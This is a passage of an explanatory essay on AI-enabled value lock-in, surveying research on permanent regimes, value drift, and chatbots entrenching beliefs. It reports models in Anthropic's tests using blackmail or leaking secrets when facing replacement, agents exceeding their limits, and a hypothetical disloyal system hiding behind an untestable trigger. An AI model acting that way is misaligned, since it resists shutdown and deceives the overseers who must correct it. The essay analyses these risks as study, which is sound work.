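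Even a small yearly risk of permanent capture adds up over centuries, as does an open society's risk of becoming closed. The risk of permanent capture is lower if another institution can reverse it, which is a reason to divide the power of interpretation among courts, legislatures and voters. Dividing it would matter just as much for a constitution enforced by AI systems, since somebody would still have to decide which readings were correct.

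Making amendment harder does not remove the dilemma. A two-thirds requirement stops a faction with 60% support from entrenching itself, but it also stops a majority of that size from correcting a founder's mistake.

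## Whether the causes of past change could be removed

Every regime in the historical record had mortal rulers, foreign rivals and subjects who could rebel. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. If they are right, the lifespans of past empires are a poor guide to how long a future regime could last.

### The argument and its premises

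The argument begins with four causes of past instability, which overlap and may not be the only ones.

| Cause | Example | How it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | A new leader takes over with different aims | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
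| New technology | Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy | Nothing important is left to invent, or one power is too strong for an invention to matter |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal machines replace soldiers and police |

Foreign countries can change a regime without invading. Japan had almost eliminated guns during its long isolation but began rearming after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

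The case for lock-in then rests on three premises, all of which assume that AGI exists:

- People could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
- An institution staffed by AGI systems could go on pursuing those values competently and faithfully.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nobody else could stop it.

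Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the institution could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Their confidence varies from step to step, as the table shows.

| Claim | Confidence in the Forethought paper |
|---|---|
| Values can be preserved | Seems solid |
| AGI systems can have the intended aims and keep them | Less certain, because no argument rules out every source of drift |
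| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | Seems solid |
| A civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years | Especially confident, since it could stop changing altogether |
| A society could be stable for trillions of years | More likely than not if no aliens interfere, and at least 20% |

These claims are about whether lock-in is feasible, and the paper says little about how likely it is. Lock-in could be feasible but still unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that million-year stability is feasible, a 30% chance that one power will become dominant if it is feasible, and a 20% chance that this power will then choose to make itself permanent. The chance of lock-in by this route would then be only about 5%.

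### Preserving values without errors

A written constitution preserves little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a technology invented long after they died. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead, either a copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed a huge number of difficult cases with the founders.

Error correction could keep the stored mind unchanged. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1) and reset any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and a computer makes this correction every year.

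| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |
| 31 | 1 in 4 × 10²³ |

With 31 copies, a mind that took up a million billion bits would have about a 0.3% chance of even one error in a million years. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations the same way, by performing each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

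Keeping many copies of a record protects it only if the copies fail independently. If some event had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the chance of losing the record within a million years would be 63%, however many copies there were. The Forethought paper therefore proposes spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

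Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. That is slightly too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. But most of this risk comes from pandemics, which would not affect machines, and from asteroids and volcanoes that could raise enough dust to kill crops. An AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive without sunlight for years, so its risk from nature would be much lower, though a deliberate attack is harder to rule out.

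### Consulting the originals

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but the program may still reach different judgments after learning about a changed world. If an AI system's aims are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as people's seem not to be, new knowledge might change those aims. The concepts the founders used to define the aims could also change in meaning.

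Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose countering drift by storing the original system and restarting it whenever an important question arises. The restarted system would have had no time to drift, and would need to learn only enough to judge the case. The institution could brief several copies of the original in different ways, let them argue, and take a vote. It could also reset its ordinary working systems often, and have less experienced copies supervise those that need long experience. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares consulting the original system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

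Voting is less reliable among identical minds than among stored bits, because identical minds are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a clever but bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of nine copies. The chance that it persuades a majority is 0.09% if the copies respond independently, but 10% if they all respond alike. Briefing the copies differently makes their responses more independent, but they still share whatever weakness makes the argument persuasive.

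The Forethought paper suggests that an institution could keep its systems from hearing arguments that would mislead every copy. If it feared drift enough, it could ban philosophy, and even confused values could survive if nobody examined them. It could also halt technological progress so that its systems never faced a truly new situation. This would probably work for millions of years, but a society that halted progress too early could not leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

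Drift is also hard to define. Under one proposed test, a better informed copy has drifted if a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of its views, would be confident that it had broken a rule the less informed copy never wanted broken. This test would catch a real betrayal, but it would also let the founders' ignorance block moral progress. Restored American founders of 1789, for example, might well have rejected votes for women. The institution would be stable in either case, so this is an objection to building it, not to the claim that someone could build it.

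### Leaders who never die

Preserved minds would also solve the problem of succession, but it is unclear how much past change succession caused. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. In a post on Econlib (2010), he blamed the Soviet collapse on a half-hearted new generation of communists under Gorbachev. He wrote that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

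*As the Generations Churn*, from The Scholar's Stage, gives some support to this view. It describes Stalin's worry that the next generation could not provide ideological leadership. The officials who followed him wanted to make Soviet institutions orderly and had little interest in revolutionising them again.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, estimated that if nobody aged, the average dictator would rule for four years longer, an increase of a third from about 12 years. If we treat the risks as constant, a dictator's yearly chance of losing power falls from 8.3% to 6.3%, so three-quarters of the risk is unrelated to age. Under the same assumption, an ageless dictator would have an even chance of lasting 11 years.

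Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Sandberg's figure is about how long one person keeps power, while Caplan's claim is about how much a regime's aims change when someone else takes over. Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office, so ageing may do little to bring them down but still change their values a lot.

Ageing may also matter more than it used to. According to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. One explanation he considers is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal. If so, old age now makes up a larger share of their risk of losing power, and ending ageing would add more years to their rule than it would have in the past.

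The Soviet and Chinese cases are weaker evidence than Caplan suggests. Torigian (2023) notes in *A Hard Act to Follow* that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power. But his book on the two power struggles, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, argues that Khrushchev and Deng won through personal standing and political manoeuvring rather than the appeal of their policies. On that account, the outcome of a succession depends partly on chance, and a hardliner might have won. North Korea has had two successions without liberalising.

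A ruler can also change course while in power. Lenin allowed private trade in 1921, after years of trying to suppress it. Immortality would remove the uncertainty over who succeeds a ruler, but it would not by itself stop him from changing his mind.

### Whether AI systems keep to their aims

The second premise requires alignment, meaning AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. The Forethought paper argues that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could forbid rival systems. They would also not need to share the exact values of the institution's founders. Founders might choose AI systems whose values stay close to theirs rather than many generations of human heirs, each with somewhat different values.

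Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI agents keep to the goals they are given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue others. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some extent.

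In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies where they could read emails and act without approval. Models from every developer sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. In 2026, developers were still finding that some of their most capable agents exceeded the limits set for them.

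These results count against any claim that present methods could produce AI systems fit to staff an institution for a million years. They count less against the claim that better methods could, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that individual systems may drift, and they rely on resets and supervision to catch those that do. Good behaviour over 75,000 words is also weak evidence of good behaviour over centuries. Anthropic's test shows that loyalty to an original goal can make a system resist its operators' later decisions, which founders who want lock-in might welcome but everyone else would have reason to fear.

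Testing cannot fully establish that an AI system is loyal. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. A disloyal system could therefore behave perfectly until it received the factors of a number that its testers were unable to factor, a signal they could not include in any test. The institution could supervise any system that encountered such an input, or examine its internal workings for signs of a plan. Examining them would depend on how well people or other AI systems can interpret those workings, which the Forethought paper treats as uncertain.

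If alignment fails, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than politics to continue as usual. They leave open whether that world would be stable.

### Competitors, rivals and surprises

A dominant institution would also have to control everyone who did not share its aims. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a machine guard working around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year for each person guarded, more than six times the average income worldwide. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slowest historical rate in the Forethought paper, the annual cost per person would be about $2,400 after 20 years.

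Such close surveillance may be unnecessary. If machines did all the institution's work, a strike could not hurt it, and it would mainly have to prevent people from building powerful weapons or escaping into space. The main doubt concerns cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Competition could also arise among the institution's own systems and their successors. Suppose one in a billion of them develops slightly different aims, which happen to make these systems grow 0.1% a year faster in number than the rest. If nobody intervenes, they make up half of the total after about 21,000 years, so even a tiny advantage is enough for a takeover within a million years. Error correction prevents the copying mistakes that let biological viruses evolve, but different experiences would still make the systems differ. The institution would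 therefore have to keep finding and resetting variants for as long as it lasted.

The third premise is solid mainly because it assumes that one institution already has uncontested economic and military power, which is the hardest condition to meet. No institution has ever had such power worldwide, and rival states could copy an institution's technology before it became dominant. Aliens might eventually become rivals, although the models cited in the paper suggest that humanity will not meet any for billions of years.

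Unforeseen causes of collapse are a good reason to be less confident that an institution would last, but they do not make lock-in impossible. If every possible institution faced a substantial risk each year, something would be bound to go wrong over a million years. But if there is a 30% chance that an overlooked cause would destroy the institution, and the risk of collapse is otherwise one in ten million per year, it still has a 63% chance of lasting that long.

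### Designed successors and defensible borders

MacAskill's Forethought essay adds several mechanisms, not all of which require a world government. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

Values have changed partly because children do not simply copy their parents, and designing new minds could remove this cause. If most future beings are AI systems, or if parents can choose their children's preferences, each generation could create a next one that shares its values. A dictator would not need to spy on people designed to support him. Values could also become fixed in a free society if parents everywhere chose to have children who shared the prevailing morality.

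People might also learn to modify themselves. A religious believer could choose to become unable to doubt, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it permanent. Such a change would be hard to undo if it included a wish to keep it. A person who wanted to obey a certain teacher, and to go on wanting this, would have no reason to reverse the change. Self-modification would matter most if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

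In one of MacAskill's examples, Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict. Each copy of Stalin, for example, might want to be the only one in charge. They consider purpose-built AI systems more promising than copied humans for this reason.

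Borders could also become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually learned to overcome both. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage last, especially between stars. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Whoever settled those systems first might then keep them forever.

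But a star system that nobody could conquer might still go through revolutions, because defence dominance removes only one of the four causes of change, foreign intervention.

### Whether anyone would want permanence

Even if all of this were possible, rulers might not choose it. The Forethought paper concedes that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goal they could not change later. Most people know they have been wrong before, and an irrevocable commitment would prevent them from acting on what they learned later.

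This objection applies more to the ruler's freedom than to anyone else's. A dictator could protect his regime from every influence except his own decisions. He could still change it, but his subjects would be as unable to do so as if he had bound himself too. If he also lived for a very long time, the regime's persistence would depend on whether he ever chose to reconsider it.

Rivals may want irrevocable commitments because they do not trust each other. Two countries could jointly design AI systems to enforce a treaty and put those systems in control of both armies. Each side would give up its freedom to break the treaty in return for knowing that the other could not break it either. For this to work, each country would need some way to verify the systems' actual goals.

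Rulers might also seek stability to survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If political upheavals also sped up tenfold, a regime with a 3% yearly chance of ending would face a yearly chance of about 26%. Its leaders would have a selfish reason to secure their position, even if they cared nothing about the distant future. Once they had paid for surveillance and machines that obeyed them, extending their rule further might be cheap.

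Leaders' reluctance to make permanent commitments is a reason to doubt that they would set out to build an unchangeable regime. It is weaker evidence against gradual lock-in, in which leaders secure their regime for a few decades at a time and never face a single decision about the next million years.

### Entrenchment that nobody intends

AI might also entrench beliefs without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that chatbots could do this by learning beliefs from their users and repeating them back. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while its alternatives fade. In its formal model, the term means that a belief has become irreversibly entrenched.

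In the model, people try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. They do not talk to one another, but they all share their estimates with one AI system, which combines them and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, pass their inflated confidence on to the AI, and receive it back in later reports.

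The result depends on three quantities: the total number of people and AI systems, N; the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, λ₁; and the weight that each person gives to the AI's belief, λ₂. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, the effect of an early error fades, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is 1.1, the effect grows more than 100-fold over 50 round trips. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they cannot offset this growth, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. Qiu and colleagues proved this result and confirmed it in simulations with the product below and above 1.

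Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 people and one AI system, it is met if both weights exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also keeps trust fixed, but real people might trust the AI less after it repeatedly misled them.

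They then replaced the equations with language models. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. For example, on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 in 200 rounds. Because one model played every part, the agents may have drifted towards the model's existing biases. They also received no new outside evidence that could have corrected them.

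The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely unrelated). The table shows their main measure, which covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

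| Test | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Trend over time among GPT-4 conversations | Fell (p < 0.05) |
| Trend over time among GPT-3.5 conversations | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Change in the trend at each of three model updates | Downward each time (p < 0.05) |
| Effect of updates on the most active 1% of users | Downward (p = 0.07) |

The downward turns at all three updates suggest a feedback loop but do not establish one. A new version might answer differently and so prompt different follow-up questions, even if it had learned nothing from users. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results for one of the updates. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not yet certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments as the next step.

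### Assistants that remember who you were

Personal assistants could also entrench values by holding users to their past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models this. Each simulated person has a set of values, and changing circumstances determine which values would serve that person best. People learn from their circumstances, copy their neighbours and explore a little at random. Each also has an assistant that estimates their values from past behaviour and pulls them towards that estimate.

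The assistant slows its user down because its picture is always slightly out of date. The table gives results calculated from the model's equations with its standard settings, for one person without neighbours or random exploration. In the last row, the assistant updates its picture five times as fast.

| Strength of the assistant's pull | Distance behind steadily changing circumstances | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
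|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5, with faster updating | 0.08 | 27 |

The user has no easy way to notice the problem. Under steady change, the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them stays at 0.02 however strong the pull is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when that gap grows, so they rely on it more than 99% of the time even as both fall further behind.

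The delay could spread to institutions. In an extended version of the model, circumstances depend partly on what the population believes. If institutions respond to public values as fast as people learn from their circumstances, then without assistants society changes at 50% of the pace set by outside forces. With assistants, that falls to 33% at a pull of 0.1 and 14% at a pull of 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

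The model mostly shows delay, although the paper describes these effects as value lock-in. Once circumstances stop changing, the modelled user always reaches the new values eventually, as long as the assistant keeps learning. Permanent entrenchment requires an assistant that never updates. With a pull of 0.5, such an assistant would permanently leave its user 91% of the way back towards the old values.

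As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant loosen its pull whenever its user falls behind. But someone must decide what counts as falling behind. Their model assumes that circumstances always point in the right direction, which they acknowledge could be false. If a society were turning against human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights.

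### Whether lost diversity is lock-in

These studies measure similarity between people and slowness to change, and neither is enough for lock-in. Footbinding was almost universal in Ding County a generation before it vanished, so a uniform custom can still change quickly. Lock-in also doesn't require similarity, since two permanently opposed empires could both be locked in.

The norms model separates the two effects. In stable circumstances, strong social influence makes groups with different needs converge on the same values, while personal assistants don't affect the values people end up with. An assistant that holds everyone to their past could preserve diversity while making it harder for anyone to change.

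Qiu and colleagues recognise that a loss of diversity is a weaker condition than lock-in, and treat it as an early indicator. It works as an indicator only if it predicts that the lost views will not return. A year of conversations cannot show this, especially when diversity rose among users of one of the two models. A more direct test would be to randomly assign some people to stop using chatbots, give everyone good evidence against a belief that had spread, and see who changed their minds. If the belief faded quickly in both groups, it had not been locked in.

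Even a belief that survived such a test might not last. The simulated population in the norms model never changes, so Tomašev and colleagues limit their conclusions to periods within a single generation. A child has no past values for a new assistant to preserve, and might grow up with different values from the previous generation unless parents or governments choose what the assistant teaches.
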